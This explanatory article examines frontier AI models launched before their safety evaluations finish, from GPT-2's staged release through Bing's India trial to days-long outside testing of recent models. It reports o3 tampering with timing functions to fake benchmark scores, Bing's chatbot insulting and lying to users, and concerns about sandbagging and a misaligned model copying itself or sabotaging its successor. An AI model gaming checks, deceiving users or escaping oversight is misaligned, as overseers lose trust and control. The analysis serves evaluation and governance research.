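# Releasing frontier AI models while their safety evaluations are still running

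## What is tested before a model is released, and how a release can come first

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Before a company sells a new one, it normally runs two sorts of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether the model could seriously help someone cause grave harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Alignment evaluations measure whether the model acts as its developer and users intend, including when nobody is watching. In practice, testing and release overlap, partly because release happens in steps, starting with the developer's own engineers and ending with the public, and partly because testing has no clear point at which it is finished.

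### From checkpoint to launch

During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Each is a working model that staff can run, test or share, and it may behave differently from the released version. Testing usually starts on these checkpoints. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, quotes Google DeepMind's policy, under which the company may run capability tests at the end of a training run and again on several candidates for release.

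Outside organisations test models after the developer's own tests or alongside them. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). However, Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, reports in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outside testers often worked on the final checkpoint, shortly before its public release.

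OpenAI and Anthropic each then decide internally whether to release the model, and outside testers have no vote. At OpenAI, staff write one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards that limit harm, such as training the model to refuse, filters that block requests, and monitoring. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated "Responsible Scaling Officer" judge whether the risk assessment is adequate.

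Companies base these decisions on a safety framework, a published policy that links a model's measured capabilities to required safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the company must do more. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model at that level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, "Critical", it requires safeguards while the model is still in development. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 set capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment.

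*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are harsh for a young field, and the scores measure the documents rather than the companies' conduct. The paper's more useful finding is that phrases like "as appropriate" often make it impossible for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. Anthropic has since loosened its policy. Earlier versions committed the company to bring its models' risks down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argues that if one careful developer pauses, the least careful ones set the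 pace of development.

After deciding to release a model, the developer launches it and normally publishes a system card (some companies say "model card") at the same time, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes "Risk Reports", which assess the danger from all its public models and some internal ones together. It publishes these every three to six months rather than with each launch.

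Developers first release a model internally, well before launch, when their own staff and automated systems start using it for real work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out three stages: research in sealed-off computing environments, then internal deployment with alignment tests and close monitoring, then external deployment. During 2026, attention moved earlier still, to training. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now wanted stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns from rewards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British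 government's model-testing body, agreed in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development itself.

### What the tests involve, and why they take time

OpenAI's biology testing for GPT-5 is a clear example of a dangerous-capability evaluation. The company gave a panel of experts a "helpful-only" model, a variant that answers any request, however harmful. Each expert worked through their own biological scenario from beginning to end, then scored how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The variant matters because the ordinary model may refuse to answer, and a refusal shows that its safeguards held on that occasion without showing how much it could have helped.

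For alignment, OpenAI has a method called Deployment Simulation, which uses recent usage data to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release. OpenAI acknowledges that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service handling 100 million messages a day, behaviour just below that rate would occur about 500 times daily.

Other alignment evidence, including what deployment monitoring finds, comes only from use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which testers look for problems. With one model built for long tasks, OpenAI saw incidents during internal use, paused that use, and turned the failures into new tests. Finding such failures is the best reason for letting staff use a model before every alignment test is complete, though it also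 means that the unexpected behavior happens on the company's own systems.

Dangerous-capability tests are slow for a different reason. A model's score depends on how hard testers work to draw out its best performance, a process called elicitation. A model may fail a hacking task when asked plainly, then succeed with a better prompt, a tool for running code, more computing time or a few hundred attempts. Testers may also retrain it, either to stop it refusing or to make it better at the task. METR (2024) gave three reasons for this effort. Someone may modify the model later, for instance after stealing it. Users of a popular model will together try far more approaches than any test team. Outside testers may also worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail their particular tasks.

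Safety testing takes weeks when done properly. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it retrained the model adversarially to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few organisations outside the big laboratories have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so outside assessors reviewed the method and results instead. The review alone took weeks, and it led OpenAI to change the procedure.

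Ruling out a dangerous ability takes longer than finding one. A success largely settles whether a model can do a dangerous task, perhaps in an afternoon, but a failure may only mean that the testers prompted it badly. Results from unfinished testing are therefore more likely to underestimate a model's abilities than to overestimate them. Even finished tests can underestimate them. OpenAI's framework treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in the world.

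In alignment tests, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour, or deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. More testing time would not obviously solve these problems.

### Levels of access

Developers can open a model in steps, and the steps differ in how far they can go back.

| Level | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
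| Internal use | Its own staff and automated systems | Access, at once |
| Selected partners | Chosen customers, researchers or public bodies | Access, partner by partner |
| Public preview | Anyone who signs up, on notice that the model may change | Access, with some complaint |
| General availability | All customers, who build products on it | Access, though those products may break |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware to run it | Nothing, once copies exist |

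Weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. Whoever has them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) conclude in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that a model with dangerous abilities may be fit to offer from the company's own servers, with restrictions, if it reliably refuses dangerous requests, but that its weights are not fit to publish. Services that let customers retrain a hosted model fall between these two cases, because customers have used them to undo safeguards.

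A model released as a "public preview" can reach as many people as one in general availability, and the label makes no difference to anyone who wants to misuse the model.

Withdrawing access also doesn't undo what happened while it lasted. This is a particular problem for internal use, which looks like the safest level because it involves the fewest people. Inside the company, a model may have access to sensitive systems, and Anthropic notes in its policy that internal tools can be less restricted than public products. Apollo Research worries that a misaligned model could start running unauthorised copies of itself there, or tamper with the training of its successor. Switching the model off afterwards would not undo any changes to the successor. Theft is a risk at every level, and thieves who copy the weights of an unreleased model have in effect released it.

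### Four situations that look alike from outside

The complaint that a company released a model before testing it can mean any of four things, and different ones may apply to different tests in the same launch.

The clearest case is a concurrent release, in which users get access while evaluations bearing on the release decision are still running. To establish this, an outsider needs to know when each evaluation started and finished, when the company decided to release, and when it opened each level of access. A system card published on launch day is weak evidence either way. It proves that the company had some results by then, but unless it gives dates, it does not prove that the company had all of them.

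A company may instead have finished its tests, but on an earlier checkpoint or a different configuration from the one it released. This is sometimes deliberate and proper, as with the helpful-only model in the biology tests. It becomes a gap in testing when nobody checks whether the later changes matter. AISI recommends testing again after significant changes, such as adding web search, a longer working memory or a retraining service, any of which can make a model more capable. The evidence needed here is a record of the exact model version, tools, settings and safeguards used to produce each result. Published reports have often been too vague to provide this. When Meta reported finding no "meaningful uplift" to malicious actors from its Llama 3.1 model, Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether the company had tested it with or without safeguards.

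In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, annawang (2026) proposed that developers file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights, and any change to the weights changes it. The developer could then use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, perhaps ten to begin with. The filing would show which version existed on which day without revealing the model. It would not show how well anyone had tested that version, and the hash would not cover the filters and tools around the weights.

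Sometimes a company has finished its tests but not published the results. On launch day this looks the same as unfinished testing, because in both cases there is no system card. If a card arrives weeks later, readers can tell the two apart only if it says when the tests were done, and even then they are relying on the company's word. A dated report filed with an auditor or a regulator before launch would be much better evidence. For models used internally, Anthropic's rules give it 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model poses significantly greater risks, of misalignment or of automating research, than the models it has already analysed in public.

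Finally, the company may have finished its own tests while outside testers had not, or had never had access. The testers are best placed to describe this, since they know which version they had, for how long, and what they did not get to. But their contracts may limit what they can disclose. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require testers to get written approval before publishing and treat the output of unreleased models as confidential. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported on newer principles under which laboratories get time to fix problems before publication and may request redactions. Under the terms Apollo Research agreed with OpenAI in November, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable,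 and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. These terms improve on the older ones, but where the older ones apply, an outsider can infer almost nothing from a tester's silence at launch, because the tester may have found no problem, run out of time, or still be waiting for permission to publish.

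## Staged release and the first early launches, 2019 to 2023

In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model in steps and decides before each step whether to continue. In AI, the practice largely began with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards. It continued text that a user gave it, usually needed a few tries to produce something good, and sometimes made basic errors, such as describing fires burning under water. But its best samples stayed coherent for a page or more, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to fake news articles, impersonate others and automate spam.

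### GPT-2 in four sizes

The full GPT-2 model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. With *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI released a version less than a tenth of that size and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. The comparison is loose, since no repair would have stopped GPT-2 from writing spam. OpenAI mainly wanted to give other people time to prepare. It expected some researchers to reproduce the model anyway, but thought that withholding it would limit how many did so at first.

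OpenAI set out its plan for stages only in May, when it released the second size.

| 2019 | Largest version anyone could download | Access to larger versions |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI only |
| May | 355 million | Partners in AI and security research |
| August | 774 million | Four research institutions, studying the full model |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | None larger |

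(OpenAI's first posts give slightly lower counts for the three smaller versions.)

Between releases, OpenAI wanted to learn how easily people could get coherent text from each size of model, whether anyone was misusing the versions already out, and how soon others would publish something similar. It also looked at demand for useful applications. Its partners studied questions it could not easily answer alone. Cornell University tested whether people believed the text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect generated text.

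The results in August were fairly worrying. OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had chosen the better GPT-2 samples to imitate a disinformation campaign. OpenAI also estimated that a useful detector of machine-written text would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, but existing methods reached only the low to mid-90s. It planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change that plan.

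When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it could not know of every threat. Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. Readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August, and OpenAI said this small increase made it more inclined to release the full model.

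That last argument has a weakness that applies to staged releases generally. OpenAI compared the full model with the version it had released three months earlier. The increase was more than four times as large when measured from the version released in May, which had scored 6.07. If a developer judges each step only against the previous one, it can reach a level of risk that it would never have accepted in a single step. The remedy is to decide beforehand what result would stop the release. OpenAI had named the kinds of evidence that might change its mind, but not how much of it would be enough. The closest it came to a threshold was its estimate of how well detectors would need to perform, and it released the full model with a detector that fell well short of that.

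By November, the decision mattered less than it had in February. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, and other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Each stage put model weights on the internet, so OpenAI could not undo it.

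### Was the caution worth it?

Some researchers thought so, and others called it a publicity stunt, as MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) recounted that August. The charge was common enough that KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), an article by a former OpenAI intern, addressed it. The announcement brought OpenAI a great deal of attention, but that doesn't show that the company cared more about attention than caution. Its willingness to pay for nine months of follow-up research with outside partners counts somewhat against the charge.

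Within weeks of the announcement, the digital-rights group EFF made a better criticism. It took no position on whether OpenAI should withhold the model, but objected that the company was hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them. The studies that might have provided that evidence came out in August and November, after OpenAI had made its decision.

The other complaint was that withholding GPT-2 blocked research. For several months this was true of research on the full model, since only OpenAI and its chosen partners could examine it. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, made the case for release because its author felt this side had received little thoughtful attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that AI research could not progress sustainably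 unless researchers considered how people might misuse what they released.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, recommended that independent audits take place during a staged release and that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Auditors chosen by the developer may fear losing their access if they report something unflattering, and a neutral board would reduce that fear.

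### Six months of testing for GPT-4

By 2022 OpenAI was selling access to models on its own servers rather than publishing their weights. It launched GPT-4 in March 2023, about six months after training ended. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, drawing on a 2025 Financial Times report, says GPT-4 was tested for six months and a later model for only days.

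OpenAI spent part of that time having outside experts try to get harmful answers from the model. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023), they succeeded, and the answers included material useful for planning attacks. OpenAI's report on the tests had a three-page section on the spread of conventional and unconventional weapons. After the launch, other weapons experts tried the public version, which OpenAI had trained further to respond appropriately. That training apparently helped, since they rarely got anything alarming, but they could still trick the model into doing things its designers had tried to prevent.

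One GPT-4 tester later recalled that some dangerous capabilities appeared only two months into testing. This is only one person's account, but it is consistent with the fact that eliciting a model's capabilities can be slow. If it is right, a test of one or two weeks would have missed those capabilities.

People therefore often cite GPT-4 as an example of a careful launch, but OpenAI was not the only company offering it to users.

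### The trial in India

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, was building GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board for such cases, and it reviewed GPT-4. Microsoft later said that they had set up the board's procedures in 2021, well before any law required them, and that the board reviewed models above agreed capability thresholds before their first release or later deployment.

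Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, before the board had approved it. US Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) raised this in a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that Microsoft first denied the test, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee came forward and reporters pressed the company.

Later accounts add that people at OpenAI knew. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an April 2026 New Yorker investigation found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that users were not told which model they were using. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, an OpenAI employee asks board member Tasha McCauley whether she knows about "the breach" in India, which Altman had not mentioned in the hours he had just spent briefing the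 board. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also says Altman did not tell the board. It adds that he told the directors the joint safety board had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved one.

These accounts are second-hand and may share some sources. They also differ on an important detail, because the New Yorker passage calls the model an early version of ChatGPT and the others call it GPT-4. Still, Microsoft's admission is strong evidence that the trial happened without approval. The joint board may well have reviewed GPT-4 properly afterwards, but the rule required it to do so before the trial.

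OpenAI's side is harder to establish. Windows Central reported that the company's lead counsel had rejected the allegations in one account of Altman's removal, but that account covered many things besides the India trial, and it is unclear which allegations the lawyer meant.

In February 2023, before the question of approval became public, a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020. The spokesperson said the tests used "earlier models" and that what Microsoft learned from them had informed the new Bing. This account describes a longer and more ordinary programme of trials, and it may be accurate, but it doesn't establish which model Indian users were talking to at the end of 2022.

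### Bing goes public

Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and opened a preview to a small but growing group of users. OpenAI launched GPT-4 under its own name about five weeks later, so members of the public were already using a version of the model during the last part of the six months of safety work before that launch. Microsoft had also done its own safety work by then. Its president, Brad Smith, said that researchers, engineers and policy experts had studied the possible harms and built new ways of measuring them. One safeguard was a "metaprompt" (Microsoft, 2023), a set of standing instructions meant to keep the chatbot's behaviour in line with company principles.

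Within days of its launch, users reported that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot insulted them, lied, sulked and claimed to have identified its enemies. A two-hour conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it, left the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose "deeply unsettled". By 18 February 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI were trying to reassure the public, as Mollman (2023) described in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*.

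The trouble tended to come in long conversations, so Microsoft limited each one to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. The limit was crude, but Microsoft could apply it to every user at once because the model ran on its own servers. Digital Trends reported that Microsoft then raised the limit gradually as it improved the system. Business Today (2023), summarising a Wall Street Journal report that June, wrote that the repairs had taken several months and that Bing still often gave wrong answers. The same report said that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing. By June OpenAI had an interest in that story and was competing with Microsoft for customers, but Bing's problems after launch showed that the warning was sound.

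Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, defended the early launch. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying of Roose's conversation that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". His argument has some merit, because few test plans in 2022 would have included a journalist prompting a search engine to talk about itself for two hours.

Microsoft could have learned before the February launch that its chatbot could turn hostile, because users in India had already complained on the company's own forum. The chatbot had told one of them that she was "irrelevant and doomed", and another wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Fortune dates one complaint to 23 November 2022, more than ten weeks before the launch. When Gupta, the user who posted it, suggested sharing screenshots, the chatbot called this futile and desperate. The customer service representative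 on the forum asked whether the post was about Bing.

Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, said after the launch that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. The trial had produced evidence of the problem, but nobody responsible for the launch had read it. Microsoft also had reason to look, because in 2016 it had taken down an earlier chatbot, Tay, within 24 hours of its release after it began posting racist messages.

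### Two beliefs that lasted

By the end of this period, developers believed that they could widen access to a model step by step, and that real use would reveal things their tests had missed. Both beliefs are reasonable, but they depend on conditions that the early cases did not always meet.

Widening access in steps works only if the developer controls the steps. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the weights 12 days later, which ended the staging. The paper adds that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so a stage of a few days can yield little of it. The India trial failed in another way. It was in principle a sensible small step before a big one, but the body that was supposed to approve it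 had not done so.

Learning from use also works only if someone collects the failures and can delay the next step because of them. It suits some dangers much better than others. People complain about a rude chatbot and the developer fixes it, but someone who gets real help with a weapon has no reason to report it.

By 2025 OpenAI had made "iterative deployment", its term for learning from use, a central part of its public case for how it handles safety. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy lead who co-wrote the 2019 GPT-2 announcement, accused the company of rewriting the history of that release. He objected that OpenAI now seemed to want overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would hold anything back, and otherwise to "just keep shipping" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had held GPT-2 back in 2019 on much weaker evidence.

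## Testing time falls from months to days, 2024 to early 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, and The Washington Post reported two months later that staff had run the framework's tests in one week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. Three people familiar with the launch told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to meet a date chosen by the company's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

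A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but thought a week was enough to complete the tests. Seeing in April that time would be short, he had agreed a fallback with senior managers, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that they could start as soon as the model was ready. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

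The fallback was sensible because it gave OpenAI a way to respond to a bad result without canceling the launch, but it didn't help if a week of testing missed a problem.

Lindsey Held, a spokesperson for OpenAI, denied that it had cut corners on safety but acknowledged that its teams had found the launch stressful. She added that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and would allow more time in future. The member of the preparedness team said they had told themselves, "Let's not do it again."

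### What was untested when GPT-4o launched

Many employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and it did. OpenAI rated the model medium risk in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published on 8 August, twelve weeks after the launch. Medium was the highest level at which the company's framework then allowed a release. The rating came from one category, persuasion, where GPT-4o's text was more persuasive than professional writers' articles in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI rated the model low risk for cyberattacks, for biological and similar weapons, and for acting autonomously. GPT-4o failed all 100 trials of the tasks an AI would need to complete to copy itself elsewhere and acquire resources. A week may well be long enough to establish that a model is that far below a threshold.

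More than 100 outside experts tested successive versions of GPT-4o between early March and late June, finishing about six weeks after the public got the model. This was less serious than it looks, because most of their work concerned speech, and OpenAI had launched GPT-4o in May with text output only. The staged release allowed problems with speech to be found and addressed before the public could use it. On rare occasions during testing, the model answered in an imitation of the user's own voice, and OpenAI added a filter that ends the conversation if this happens.

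The release of the text model is harder to defend, because METR and Apollo Research tested it only after the public had it, too late to affect the decision to launch. METR ran it on 86 long tasks in areas like software engineering and hacking, and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo tested whether the model could scheme, meaning game the people overseeing it to achieve a goal, and thought it unlikely that GPT-4o could do so catastrophically.

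### The Financial Times report

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups "just days" to assess its models. GPT-4 had spent six months in testing. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI was about to launch o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester, who said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." It also reports a remark by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do.

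The newspaper's sources also objected to what OpenAI was testing. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, OpenAI had committed to specialised misuse tests that involve fine-tuning, or retraining, the model, but had done this only with older, less capable models. A change of wording in OpenAI's own documents is weak evidence for this. The GPT-4o card and the *o1 System Card*, for a reasoning model launched in September 2024, both mention custom training among the methods used to draw out a model's abilities. The equivalent sentence in the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, mentions only prompting and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps.

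A former technical employee complained that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then released something else. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. For its own tests of o1-preview, this seems fair: the company tested a near-final version, and the final one did slightly better on several evaluations. Outside testers were often further behind. METR worked on what OpenAI itself called "an earlier checkpoint" of GPT-4.5. When the British and American governments' institutes tested o1 that December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described their subject as "a version of" the model. (The American institute has since become CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

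OpenAI's main defence was that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI also pointed out that there was no agreed standard for procedures such as fine-tuning tests, and said it followed best practice and documented what it did.

Eight sources is a lot for a story like this, but all of them were people whose work OpenAI had made harder or who knew such people, and their complaint about time was partly about resources. According to the o3 system card, which OpenAI (2025) published five days later, METR's work on o3 and the smaller o4-mini "spanned 15 days". That is short, but longer than "just days" suggests. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI used several groups of testers and could have given them different amounts of time.

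### How long outside testers had

Companies rarely publish the dates of their own internal tests, so most of the precise figures are for outside testers. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the published figures. An AI model did the research for that list, miclchen corrected it after spot checks, and readers are advised to consult the original documents. Several figures below come only from the list and have not been checked against the system cards it quotes. The last column shows which ones. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is a second source for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

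| Model and launch | Tester | Documented time | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days, after 8 days with an early version | OpenAI |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | OpenAI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | miclchen |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's count, three weeks by METR's | OpenAI; miclchen for METR's count |
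| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Under a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days, on two checkpoints | miclchen |

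These are only the cases with disclosed figures, and they may not be typical. They also don't show a steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days in September 2024 to three weeks for GPT-5. Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, had the shortest window in the table and described its arrangements for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

Testing time fell from months to days only if GPT-4 is the starting point, and that comparison is a bit unfair. GPT-4's six months covered the whole period between training and launch, including OpenAI's own safety work, while each figure in the table covers only one outside organisation's testing. Companies also now release models more often and in smaller steps, so each model has less that is new to test. Even so, the windows are short compared with the 20 business days described as appropriate for most evaluations in a European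 code of practice. Only METR's access to GPT-5, which began four weeks before the release, comes close.

Some launches may have had no testing window. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists no public evaluation report between November 2025 and late June 2026, during which Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.5. METR spent part of that time on a different kind of exercise, a review of companies' risks.

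### Days of access and days of work

A tester with a week's access to a model gets less than a week of testing. According to a description quoted by miclchen, CAISI's access to Claude Opus 4.5 was a one-week window that "included at least 2–3 days of red-teaming", meaning attempts to make the model misbehave. Testers can spend the rest of such a window connecting the model to their systems, fixing what breaks, waiting for answers from the developer and writing up their results.

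METR published a dated log of its two weeks of work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second checkpoint should be considered final. A day later it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

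Unless the report says otherwise, its results date from after the notice about the bug. METR therefore had about two days to collect results for the draft, and at most a week before it published on 19 November. The earlier days were useful because METR practised on the early checkpoint and examined its failures, but the "two weeks" included much less than two weeks of testing the final model.

METR also spent part of the time questioning OpenAI. On 5 November it sent the company a checklist that asked, among other things, whether OpenAI had trained the model in any way that would encourage it to hide its reasoning. METR received the most important answers on 10 November. It could not verify them, but relied on them in concluding that the model was low-risk.

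METR's agreement gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and it takes no payment for its evaluations. But it warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

### What testers missed for lack of time

The clearest example is o1-preview, which did worse than models already on the market when METR first ran it with simple scaffolding. METR then adapted the scaffolding slightly, for instance by having the model generate several options at each step and choose among them. The score rose to about the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best public model on those tasks. According to OpenAI's summary of METR's findings, only a small proportion of the remaining failures seemed to reflect fundamental limits of the model.

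Testing therefore ended while the score was still rising. METR said it could not confidently set an upper limit on what o1-preview could do, and believed its results underestimated what the model could achieve with a little fine-tuning or more computing time. Without such a limit, a company cannot rule out a dangerous capability. A tester with two days instead of six might have wrongly reported that o1-preview was weaker than its competitors. METR also gave o1-preview seven difficult AI research tasks. The model made real progress on two, but slow access to it made the comparison with other models imprecise.

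METR had seven days to test GPT-4.5 and ran what OpenAI called "quick experiments", using scaffolding optimised for o1. The results seemed consistent with OpenAI's own benchmark figures, some of which METR had seen. This was a reasonable use of the week, since checking a developer's results takes less time than producing new ones. METR thought the approach promising, but it is limited by the results the developer chooses to share.

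By the time of o3, testers had a harder problem than getting a high enough score from a model, because a high score could come from cheating. METR found that o3 cheated in roughly 1% of all attempts, but much more often on some tasks. When asked to make an operation on a graphics chip run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short time.

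This also raised the possibility of a model deliberately doing badly on tests. METR saw no sign of this in o3's outputs, but noted that the outputs might not reveal it and that detecting it reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning. METR also thought that tests on a fully trained model could support only limited assurances, and suggested testing during development. It did not consider o3 a significant catastrophic risk.

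Testers need time to check whether a model cheated. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR's staff read them and decided that 14 were real cheating. METR's main measure is the "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. It was about 3 hours 48 minutes with the cheating runs counted as successes, and about 2 hours 45 minutes with them counted as failures. Short testing windows can therefore lead testers to overestimate a model as well as underestimate it, a point that Charnock and colleagues make about limited access generally.

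Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It received a first checkpoint on Saturday, 24 January 2026, and a second two days later. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo declined to provide a formal assessment "at this stage" because it expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time.

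Apollo was right to refuse to issue a rushed report. Such a report would have let Anthropic say that an independent group had examined the model for deception, and most readers would not have asked for how long. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the refusal in its system card. But it launched the model anyway, so customers got Opus 4.6 without the assessment Apollo might have produced with more time.

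### Do faster tools make up for fewer days?

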